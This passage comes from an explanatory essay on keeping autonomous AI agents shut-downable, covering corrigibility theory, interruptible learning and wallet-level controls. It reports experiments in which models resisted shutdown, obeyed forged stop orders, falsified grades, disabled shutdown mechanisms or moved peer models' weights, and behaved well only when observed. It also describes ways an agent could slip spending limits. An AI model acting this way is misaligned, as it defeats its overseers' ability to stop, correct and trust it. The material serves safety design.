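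Soares and colleagues raised a different worry, that an agent that wants to be shut down might manipulate people into stopping it, for example by threatening harm. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can prevent this. That would be harder on decentralised infrastructure, where there may be no single person who can shut the agent down. If the agent controls its own money, it can give the money away and let the rent on its machines lapse, so its employer can't withhold shutdown as a reward. If its code rules that out, it may have to alarm many machine owners or validators before enough of them act. An unreliable connection also weakens its reason to work, because it may doubt that the promised shutdown will come.

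### Ranked safety values

Nayebi argues that no single reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every world with three features: an off action that ends all reward, an action that replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn, and catastrophes that earn a positive reward by mistake. The argument covers agents that maximise the sum of one reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Such an agent avoids the off action whenever it expects more reward from carrying on, and it has a strong incentive to tamper with its reward. A single reward function might still work in a world without those features.

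His alternative is to rank five values:

1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted total of the five values, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. For example, if task outcomes score between −20 and 20, weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. An agent that acts without approval scores −83 on the first value instead of +83, a loss of 166. Better scores for truthfulness, side effects and the task could recover at most 165 of that. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, such an agent always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone. The total is still a single number, but it gets around the impossibility because obedience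 and access to the switch enter it directly and outweigh everything else.

In Nayebi's game, the human always answers a request with "on" or "off". If the human could also stay silent, the natural extension would be for the agent to keep waiting. In the trading illustration with r = 0.5, it would wait for an expected value of 4.5 even though acting at once would bring 7. Unlike an agent guided by expected value, it would still defer to the human over a bad connection, but it would do nothing during an outage. An agent that trades every second would need approval for batches of trades.

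The second value also discourages an agent from choosing the cheaper machine that loses stop orders, because that choice would reduce the chance that the switch works. But Nayebi's formula penalises increases in that chance as well as reductions. An agent would lose as much by repairing a broken link as by breaking a working one, which conflicts with the broader list that Thorstad quotes. Penalising only reductions seems an easy correction, though the proofs would need rechecking.

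A real agent would have to learn the five values from data, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the resulting chance of failure in a single round is at most a multiple of the error. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.1 gives an upper limit of 23%, and wider gaps between the weights would lower that limit.

As it stands, his theorem for agents that act over many rounds gives no useful assurance about an agent that runs for months. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the agent can score in a round, where γ is how much a reward one round from now counts compared with the same reward now. One of those margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that total, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future so steeply hardly plans at all, and the permitted chance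 of failure still grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an agent after an attacker has altered it, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that idles while P runs and does something catastrophic if P finishes. Deciding whether this agent is safe means deciding whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs. The proof only rules out a method that works for every agent, so a builder can still choose an agent simple enough to verify.

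Nayebi argues that the check becomes feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps, and that a builder could then prove an agent had passed without revealing its code. That would suit an agent in an enclave. If the agent ran on a lease, a new check could come before each renewal.

### How much resistance to expect

Thorstad thinks the literature overstates the problem these designs are meant to solve. He poses a narrower one, which he calls the catastrophic shutdown problem. The agent must shut down on request, and not try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). It must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, since people might welcome this if the agent were about to cause a disaster.

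The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't establish that this narrower problem is hard. Staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many goals the agent might have. Thorstad says that concluding the agent would resist shutdown even then requires strong assumptions about its goals and how it weighs them.

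Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem Thornley published in 2024, under which an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on the ground but drops it when told to. An urgent request is also evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

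Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) concerns situations unlike any in training. In such a situation, a reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Thorstad explains that the paper's conclusion depends on treating all reward functions that fit the training data as equally likely. He finds this implausible, because an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

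These are good objections to the claim that agents will resist shutdown by default, but they are less reassuring about agents with no operator. A shutdown request is evidence of danger only if it reaches the agent and the agent has reason to believe it. Spore.fun's agents heard from trolls all day, and an agent in that position should learn to discount anonymous demands. Harassing people or draining accounts is also far less harmful than causing extinction, so solving only the catastrophic problem would fail to address most of the likely cases.

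### What current models do

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes in detail. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

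Explicit instructions greatly reduced how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they clarified that shutdown came before finishing the task, but fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about what to do. When the team told three leading models exactly how to comply, or that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad agrees, and adds that the original experiment covered a single task, that no harm was at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one model. Ambiguity probably explains much of the original result, but it doesn't fully explain why Grok 4 kept resisting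 after two clarifications. If compliance depends on wording, builders need to settle the wording of the stop order and test it before release, because nobody can rephrase the instructions inside a sealed agent.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to remove the ambiguity. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

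The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). On Terminal-Bench, Biyani and colleagues also ran the same requests without the signature check, and separately planted forged requests in files that the models read.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Obeyed a forged request |
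|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for an impostor when they had no way to check who was asking. Gemini obeyed almost all genuine requests, but also most of the forged ones. Fable 5 and Qwen rejected nearly all the forgeries, but also ignored many real orders. The signature check greatly reduced refusals for most models, which supports building one into any agent that takes orders over a public network. Biyani and colleagues tested the planted requests only without the check, so the table doesn't show how well the check would protect against them.

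On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender wasn't the only cause. In about a quarter of all SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. In other cases, it said it had nearly finished, or took a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to hurry. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but they suggest attachment to the task more than concern for survival.

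The rates are low, but at the SWE-chat rate, an overseer of a thousand copies of an agent could expect about 14 to ignore a first order. The rates may also understate the problem if models behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the Terminal-Bench transcripts as almost certainly tests, but rated the SWE-chat transcripts about as realistic as those of ordinary use.

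Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only how models respond after a request arrives. A model that talked its operator out of sending one would have scored as perfectly compliant. They also gave the models ordinary programming goals, and an agent that had acquired its own goal in training might resist more. The tests blocked the models' further commands and recorded a decision to stop without ending any lasting process, so they don't show whether an agent with its own money and machines would have stopped running.

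## Carrying acceptance of shutdown over to copies, subagents and groups

An agent can obey every order to stop and still leave work running. Suppose the token-trading agent delegates its market research to subagents and pays to train a cheaper model as its successor. When the principal orders a stop, the agent halts at once, but its standing order remains in force. The subagents carry on if nobody told them to obey orders to stop, and the successor may never have been trained to obey them.

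One of Soares and colleagues' five requirements is that the agent's subagents and successor must also obey shutdown commands. A designer could try to penalise the agent for building any that don't, but they think penalties of this kind generally fail. An agent that still gains from the forbidden result has a reason to look for a way to get it that the designer's definition doesn't cover. They make this argument about deception, but it applies here too. If the penalty covers only "agents", the trading agent could put its plans into a contract instead.

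Designs that make a single agent accept shutdown don't automatically extend to the agents it creates. Nayebi notes that compensating an agent for stopping doesn't ensure that its subagents will also accept shutdown. With language models, a subagent is often the same model with new instructions, so it inherits the training but not the prompt. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, telling GPT-5 to comply reduced its resistance to zero. A parent agent that omits this instruction from a subagent's prompt loses that benefit.

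Small lapses add up when subagents launch more subagents. Suppose each agent launches ten others, through three levels, for a total of 1,110 subagents. If 1% of launches omit the stop instruction, and every subagent launched further down that branch also lacks it, about 32 subagents on average will be without it.

### Nayebi's guarantee for agents that launch others

Nayebi extends his five ranked values to an agent that acts over T rounds and can launch subagents. Such an agent is corrigible only if it shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with the switch or erode human control, and launches only subagents that meet the same conditions in every later round. His theorem limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step:

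chance of failure ≤ E × M × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

E combines the agent's planning error with the error in its learned values. M is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, after a deduction for the influence of future rewards, so wider margins make it smaller. γ is again the weight of the next round's rewards and must be below 1/9. With γ = 0.05, the factor in brackets is 1 for one round, 421 for three and 168,421 for five. Over five rounds, the limit rules something out only if E × M is below about six millionths.

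A second limit concerns the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occurs, the chance that the loss ever exceeds a level λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Since λ can't be more than 1, this limit is about 61% at best and above 99% over 100 rounds, so it gives an overseer almost no assurance.

The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that subagents inherit their parent's values. Nayebi defines launching so that every subagent receives those values unchanged, and he counts only the parent's own failures. If each of 100 subagents had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Copies of one model probably share their faults, so a group might go longer without any failure and then have many at once.

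A builder can make the assumption true by having a small conventional program start every subagent and always pass on the same values. The assumption no longer holds once the agent can rent a machine and start any program it likes there. Nayebi acknowledges that an attacker could also overwrite a descendant's values.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that obeys every stop order may still learn to avoid situations in which people give such orders. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If both jobs take equally long, a trip outside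 earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, imposed from outside, rather than as part of the task. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as well as it would if no more interruptions were coming.

Whether a learner meets this standard depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. After an action, it moves the entry for that action towards

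reward received + γ × value of the best action in the next state.

Sarsa, a method similar to Q-learning, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose that in the next state carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and a supervisor forces a stop half the time. Q-learning values that state at 10, whereas Sarsa values it at about 5 and learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa can be made so by using the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

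The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it couldn't do if a supervisor stopped it every time. The agent therefore ignores some stop orders, and the share it ignores shrinks as it learns. One permitted schedule has it ignore a fraction c/log t of the orders after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7% after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that share, and a supervisor who interrupts only occasionally leaves the agent more room to explore. Still, an agent that trades real money should do this part of its learning in a simulation.

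Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. It shows that an agent can be both highly competent and safely interruptible, though no computer can run this particular agent.

### Two cars on a narrow road

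Making each agent safely interruptible isn't enough when agents learn alongside each other. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars are rewarded for speed and penalised for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he fears a collision, so he doesn't do this when the car behind is close. Bob, in the car behind, never takes over.

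Bob's car learns that it travels faster if it stays close behind Adam's, because Adam then doesn't brake. The extra speed outweighs the small penalty for following too closely. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he no longer dares to brake. His brakes work and his own car has never resisted his interruptions, but he can't use the brakes because Bob's car learned from those interruptions to follow closely.

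The 2016 definition doesn't transfer easily to this situation, because it compares what an agent learns with the best possible behaviour. In a group, the best behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do, and many learning methods never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn at each step. It has two conditions:

- The agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often, even as the chance that they obey an interruption rises towards certainty.
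- Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update to a table is the same however often interruptions take effect.

In symbols, with θ for the probability that an interruption takes effect, the second condition is

P(next table | current tables, state, action, θ) = P(next table | current tables, state, action).

The definition protects each step of learning but not the final outcome. Interruptions can still push the agents into some states more often than others. If a group could settle into any of several stable patterns, this may determine which one it reaches.

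Agents that see what every other agent did can meet both conditions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for *joint action learners* that explore enough and use an update rule such as Q-learning. These agents keep a table with a value for each combination of everyone's actions. Once Bob's car records that Adam braked, it can attribute the slow journey to the braking, and knowing why Adam braked would not help it predict the reward any better. But with ten agents and five actions each, an agent's table needs 9,765,625 entries for every state, compared with five if the agent tracks only its own actions.

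*Independent learners*, which track only their own actions, fail the second condition. The proof uses a game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random with probability ε, and its supervisor forces it to choose 1 with probability θ. If A chooses 0, it earns the reward only when B escapes interruption, picks at random and happens to choose 0. The chance of that is

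(1 − θ) × ε/2.

With ε = 0.2, A's chance is 10% if nobody interrupts B and 1% if the supervisor interrupts B 90% of the time. A can't see B's choice, so it attributes the difference to its own action, and what it learns about that action depends on how often the supervisor interrupts B.

### Discarding interrupted experience

The fix is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether anyone interrupted any of them. The agents then discard their experience from the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores dynamic safe interruptibility for independent learners. Bob's car would ignore every moment when Adam was braking, so it would never learn that keeping its distance slows it down.

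Discarding experience can mislead a learner. If someone removed every record that ended in a particular state, the agent would conclude that it could never reach that state. The repair avoids this because the decision to interrupt comes before the step's outcome and doesn't depend on it.

The method also discards a larger share of experience as a group grows. If a supervisor interrupts each agent independently in 1% of steps, a group of 100 keeps about 37% of its experience, and a group of 1,000 keeps about 0.004%. On a compute market, the signal would have to reach every agent at every step, but a machine owner who cuts the power has no reason to send it.

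### What carries over to language models

These theorems concern agents with a finite table of values, which language models do not have. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network might learn too much from the states that interruptions push it into. Developers generally use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model's behaviour directly, which is called policy search. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

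Most deployed language models also keep the same weights (the learned numbers that determine their output) while they work, so stopping the trading agent doesn't retrain it. But if the agent keeps notes, as Spore.fun's agents did, it could record that a certain kind of trade tends to bring a stop order, and another copy could read the note. Developers may also use records of the agent's work to train the next version.

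Discarding interrupted records as a precaution before that training could do harm. People usually stop an agent because something has gone wrong, so discarding every interrupted run would select by outcome, which violates the theorem's conditions. It would also remove the examples of an agent stopping when asked. A language model that controls its own tools may have to learn to comply, unlike the agents in the theorems, which are stopped by an outside mechanism. It would be better to keep the records of compliance and make sure that training neither rewards nor penalises the model for having been stopped.

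### Models that protect other models

A language model can also interfere with a shutdown without learning from earlier interruptions. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that held its weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not suggest preventing this, but all seven models did so at significant rates. The models inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or moved the weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching.

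Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task as unethical and asking for an appeals process. The models also protected other models they had worked with badly, though less often.

The presence of another model also affected how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time on average when it had information about a peer, and 1% of the time when it didn't. A builder who tests one copy alone could therefore badly underestimate how often copies in a group will resist shutdown.

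Google DeepMind had found in March that models almost never schemed to preserve *themselves* unless the prompt stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal's importance, so such language doesn't seem to explain her results. Her team doesn't know the cause, but possibilities include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that has given models too broad an idea of harm.

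An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, they too got different results, so the 99.7% figure does not reliably predict what the model would do today. The scenarios also forced a choice between the task and the other model's survival, so none of these rates measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

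The replication then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI. This is evidence against a specific loyalty to AI systems, and suggests something more like reluctance to get a colleague dismissed. That reluctance is still a problem for an overseer if it leads a model to falsify a report.

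Training may change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. In OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, the combined rate of four kinds of misconduct was 16.3% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 15.1% in the final version. The rate of moving weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only for moving weights would have overestimated the improvement. These results come from one small model, and another language model did some of the scoring.

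For an agent spread over many machines, these results are a reason not to let one copy certify that another has stopped. A checker that has never worked with the group would probably be less biased, but a conventional program that reads payment records and service logs would have no bias toward protecting other agents.

### What is still active after a stop order

The checker needs a question that covers the whole group. After a stop order, and once the longest permitted overrun has passed, which tasks, contracts, scheduled payments and delegated permissions can still have an effect? For the trading agent, the answer might include the following:

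| What to look for | Example | When it counts as stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A subagent is researching tokens on a rented machine | It has halted and nothing is due to restart it |
| Contracts | Anyone can still trigger the standing order | Someone has cancelled it, or it can no longer draw on any money |
| Scheduled payments | Next week's rent is due to leave the wallet | Someone has cancelled the payment |
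| Delegated permissions | Another program may withdraw dollar tokens from the wallet | Every service that accepts the permission now refuses it |

An empty list isn't always the best result, because cancelling a half-finished trade could cost the principal more than completing it, and a supplier may be owed money. Orseau and Armstrong observe that before a scheduled interruption, people would want an agent to prepare its current tasks to minimise the damage. They think this may need a completely different solution, since a safely interruptible learner acts as if nobody will interrupt it again and so has no reason to prepare. The principal should therefore decide before release which obligations may outlast a stop, and the group passes if nothing else remains active.

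Builders can rehearse shutdowns with test money. They should tell the agents to stop at random moments, including while one agent is handing work to another, and sometimes withhold the instruction from a subagent. If 300 independent rehearsals leave nothing unauthorised running, builders can be about 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. A standing order that nobody can cancel would fail the first rehearsal, when the builder can still replace it with one that expires.

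## Limits, updates and monitoring built in before release

A standing order with a set expiry date ends on that date without the agent's cooperation. Builders can put similar limits in a smart contract, in the agent's wallet, or in the conventional program that surrounds the model in an enclave. Allen and colleagues argue that reputation can't replace these limits, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after doing harm, and on decentralised infrastructure nobody can suspend it or reverse its payments. The limits hold whatever the model outputs, but they cover only actions that pass through the program enforcing them.

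### Limits in the wallet

An agent with direct access to an ordinary private key can send all its money to anyone. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) ranks this arrangement lowest on its scale of wallet controls. To restrict the token-trading agent, a builder can put its money in a smart contract and give the agent a key that can only submit requests. Suppose the cap is $1,000 an hour and the agent requests a $400 payment. The contract checks the signature, adds $400 to the agent's spending over the past hour, and checks whether the recipient is on a list of permitted addresses. If the total exceeds $1,000 or the recipient isn't listed, the contract rejects the payment.

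*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, explains that builders can also enforce limits outside the wallet. A token's contract can limit the agent's withdrawals to a set allowance, and an application's contract can give the agent a role with few powers.

An hourly cap alone isn't enough, since $1,000 an hour adds up to $168,000 a week. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, adds rolling daily, weekly and monthly budgets, and counts payments the agent has reserved but not yet made. But it approves a payment if any of the agent's active policies permits it, so a forgotten emergency policy with a $50,000 limit could override the everyday cap.

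Caps on spending suit a trading agent badly, because it gives up one asset to get another. Swapping $1,000 of ether for $995 of tokens uses up the whole hourly cap but loses only $5. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) limits the loss instead. It permits a batch of transactions only if

L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ W_max.

Here L is the value the wallet loses and V the value of the assets it gives up, both excluding payments to approved recipients. The permitted rate of loss is s, f is a small fixed allowance, and W is what the agent has already lost in the session. Suppose s is 1%, f is $1 and the session budget W_max is $200. A $1,000 trade may then lose up to $11. Under the first rule alone, an agent making one such trade a second could lose $39,600 in an hour. With the second rule, if 18 trades each lose $11, the total is $198 and the next trade can lose at most $2. The calculation relies on prices,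 so an attacker who can supply a false price could make a bad trade look fair.

A list of permitted actions restricts the agent further. Costanza, for example, can do little except donate and invest. But a single badly chosen entry, such as a contract that forwards money anywhere, lets the agent get around the rest of the list. Some dangerous actions move no money at first. If the agent authorises an outside program to withdraw its tokens, the authorisation doesn't count towards a spending cap, and the later withdrawal may bypass the wallet's checks. *Proof-Gated Signing* therefore requires that no untrusted program keeps such a permission after the batch, and that the wallet still owns its contracts.

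Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, recommends keeping hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work if the agent's other software misbehaves. A smart contract can check whether a supplier is on an approved list, but it can't detect whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent into paying, or whether the data the agent bought was any good. Gong leaves those judgements to people and to software outside the blockchain.

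### Circuit breakers and the largest loss

A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent's permissions when the agent's behaviour crosses a threshold, for example when its spending rises suddenly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes breakers that restrict one agent and breakers that pause a whole market. For the trading agent, a monitoring program could watch the blockchain and hold a key that can only suspend payments.

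Suppose the monitor takes two and a half hours to recognise a problem and suspend the agent. If the $1,000 cap applies to any 60-minute period, the agent can spend $1,000 at once, another $1,000 an hour later and a third $1,000 after two hours. With a cap of C per hour and a delay of D hours,

largest loss = C × (D rounded down + 1),

which here is $3,000. Multiplying the cap by the delay gives only $2,500, which is too low. If the cap resets on the hour instead, the agent can spend $1,000 at 12:59 and another $1,000 at 13:00, and the largest loss rises to $4,000. These figures assume that all the copies spend from one wallet. Three copies with a wallet each could lose three times as much.

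An agent with a cap of $1,000 an hour can spend the full amount immediately, so detecting the problem in five minutes rather than fifty wouldn't reduce the worst-case loss. Shortening the period of the cap would reduce it. A cap of $17 a minute allows about the same total per hour, but limits the loss to $102 if the breaker trips after five and a half minutes. However, it also prevents the agent from making any payment above $17.

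Breakers can miss slow losses. If a breaker trips at $950 an hour, an agent losing $900 an hour can lose $21,600 a day without tripping it, so the agent still needs a daily or weekly budget. A more sensitive breaker will trip by mistake. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, freezes an agent whose reasoning deviates from its mandate by more than two standard deviations. If the measurements followed a normal distribution, the system would mistakenly freeze a properly behaving agent in about 2.3% of checks, or about twice a day at 100 checks a day. People set the thresholds in *AgentCity* and can adjust them.

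A freeze can itself be expensive, for instance if it prevents the trading agent from repaying a loan on time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a graded response, ranging from higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. Normal operation resumes once the anomaly has been explained and, if necessary, fixed. The keyholders should decide when to resume, because a breaker would provide little protection if the agent could reset it.

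### Fixed lifetimes and vetoes

A fixed lifetime sets a date after which the contract rejects every request from the agent. Unlike a lease, it doesn't depend on a renewal service, and nobody can extend it unless the builders allowed for that. It ends an agent whose principal has disappeared, but also one that people still find useful. The contract needs an instruction for any remaining money, such as returning it to the principal, or the money will be stuck.

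An agent might get around its lifetime limit by sending money in advance to an account with no expiry date, which is another reason to restrict which accounts it can pay. Lifetimes are also less exact outside the wallet. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes software that checks the elapsed time before each action. An agent that starts a two-hour task one minute before the deadline would pass this check and overrun by almost two hours.

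With delayed execution, the contract announces a payment but makes it only after a waiting period, during which a guardian can cancel it. If payments above $500 wait 24 hours, a guardian who checks the blockchain every 12 hours will see each of them in time. The agent could avoid the wait by splitting $5,000 into ten payments of $500, so the threshold should apply to its total spending over a day. Delays suit donations and rent better than trades, because prices can change a lot in 24 hours.

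If a guardian with a veto is ill or has lost the key, every delayed payment goes through. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* recommends work on wallets that require a signature from a human or a more trusted agent, so that no payment goes through unless one of them approves it. This seems better for large, irreversible payments, while a veto may be enough for routine ones. A veto also gives the guardian more power than it appears to, because cancelling every rent payment will eventually shut the agent down, even though the guardian can't take its money.

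### Harm that involves no payment

The limits on money would not prevent the trading agent from harassing someone through its X account, publishing private information from its memory or deceiving the people it talks to. An agent that breaks into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, doesn't need to pay anyone.

Builders can limit some of this activity in the program around the model. By default, *AgentCity* limits an agent to 40 tool calls per task and each part of a task to 120 messages. Such limits prevent endless loops and mass spam, but an agent needs only one message to publish somebody's home address. Removing a tool is more effective than rationing it. A trading agent with no posting tool can't harass people on X, but it also can't advertise or answer questions there. This protection fails if the agent can reach the same service another way, such as by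 running its own code with internet access.

### Who may change the code

Builders will get some of these limits wrong, so they often make a contract repairable by splitting it in two. One part holds the money and looks up the address of the other, which contains the rules. Whoever holds the update key can replace the rules by changing that address. This lets the keyholder repair a fault within minutes, but the keyholder, or anyone who steals the key, can just as easily install a rule that sends them all the money. Without an update key, nobody can seize the agent this way, but it keeps every fault it had at release.

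The same problem arises in an enclave. Changing the code changes the program's digest, a short fingerprint computed from the code. A service that releases keys or money only to a program with the old digest will refuse the updated one until someone approves the new digest, and whoever can approve it effectively holds the update key.

Delaying updates makes the update key less dangerous. The keyholder publishes the new code, and the contract installs it a week later. In the meantime, users can inspect the code, withdraw their money or ask a guardian to cancel the update. But a known fault stays in place for that week, so somebody also needs the power to pause the agent at once. The notice also warns the agent, which could move its money before the update takes effect unless the wallet's limits prevent this.

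Suppose the wallet holds $50,000, a fault lets outsiders take $1,000 an hour, and people need two and a half hours to react:

| Who can change the code | Largest loss from the fault | Loss if someone steals the update key |
|---|---|---|
| A keyholder, at once | $3,000 | $50,000, immediately |
| A keyholder, after a week | $50,000 | $50,000, unless someone cancels the update |
| A keyholder, after a week, with an immediate pause | $3,000 | $50,000, unless someone cancels the update |
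| Nobody | $50,000 | None, because there is no key |

*AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. A contract could build on this rule by applying reductions at once and delaying every increase, for example by a week. A thief with the update key could then freeze the agent, but would have to wait a week to expand its permissions and take its funds.

Builders can also give up control until a set date. In 2024 members of the AI company Nous Research and of Flashbots, which develops blockchain infrastructure, tried this with TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every 30 minutes. They wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts, so they gave an enclave sole control of the agent's X account. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that after seven days the enclave would reveal the password to an administrator, who could take the account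 back or pass it to another AI.

TEE_HEE could make 336 posts in those seven days, and nobody could edit its instructions or delete a post from its account. The team could still stop it by unplugging the single machine it ran on, but they would have lost the account too unless the enclave had saved the password in recoverable form. The wallet's private key was never supposed to leave the enclave. Nous Research mentions no date for releasing the key, so the agent's ether may have remained inaccessible.

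The language model also ran outside the enclave, on OpenRouter, and the team had to trust that service to return the model's real answers. An outsider could therefore in principle have influenced what the agent wrote even during the sealed week. Sealing mainly postpones the dilemma over update keys. Nobody can repair or tamper with the agent until the seal ends, and then the administrator can do both. Sealing suits a short experiment better than an agent that holds other people's money.

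### What the blockchain and attestation show

An overseer who can't look inside the enclave can still follow the agent's payments. The blockchain records the time, amount and recipient address of each payment, and every call to a contract. It doesn't record why the agent paid or who controls the address. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* recommends that exchanges and wallet providers monitor known agent accounts and look for signs of unknown agents. Gong thinks regulated firms will also need a record that links each payment to the agent's instructions, its budget, the supplier's quote and the proof of delivery.

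In attestation, the hardware signs the program's digest, so an overseer who has the public code can build the program and check that the digests match. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a system in which the operator must also log each release publicly, so that it can't quietly give different users different versions. The system still depends on someone reading the code carefully enough to notice a problem.

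A matching digest proves that the expected code is running, but that code may still be unsafe. Digests usually cover the program as it starts, not the web pages and messages the agent reads later. Spore.fun's agents Adam and Eve ran identical code but reacted differently to the same proposal.

Enclave hardware has had repeated security failures, so overseers should treat attestation as good but not conclusive evidence. The most important limits belong in a contract, because a spending cap there still applies if someone breaks into the agent's enclave.

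### Auditing code that nobody may read

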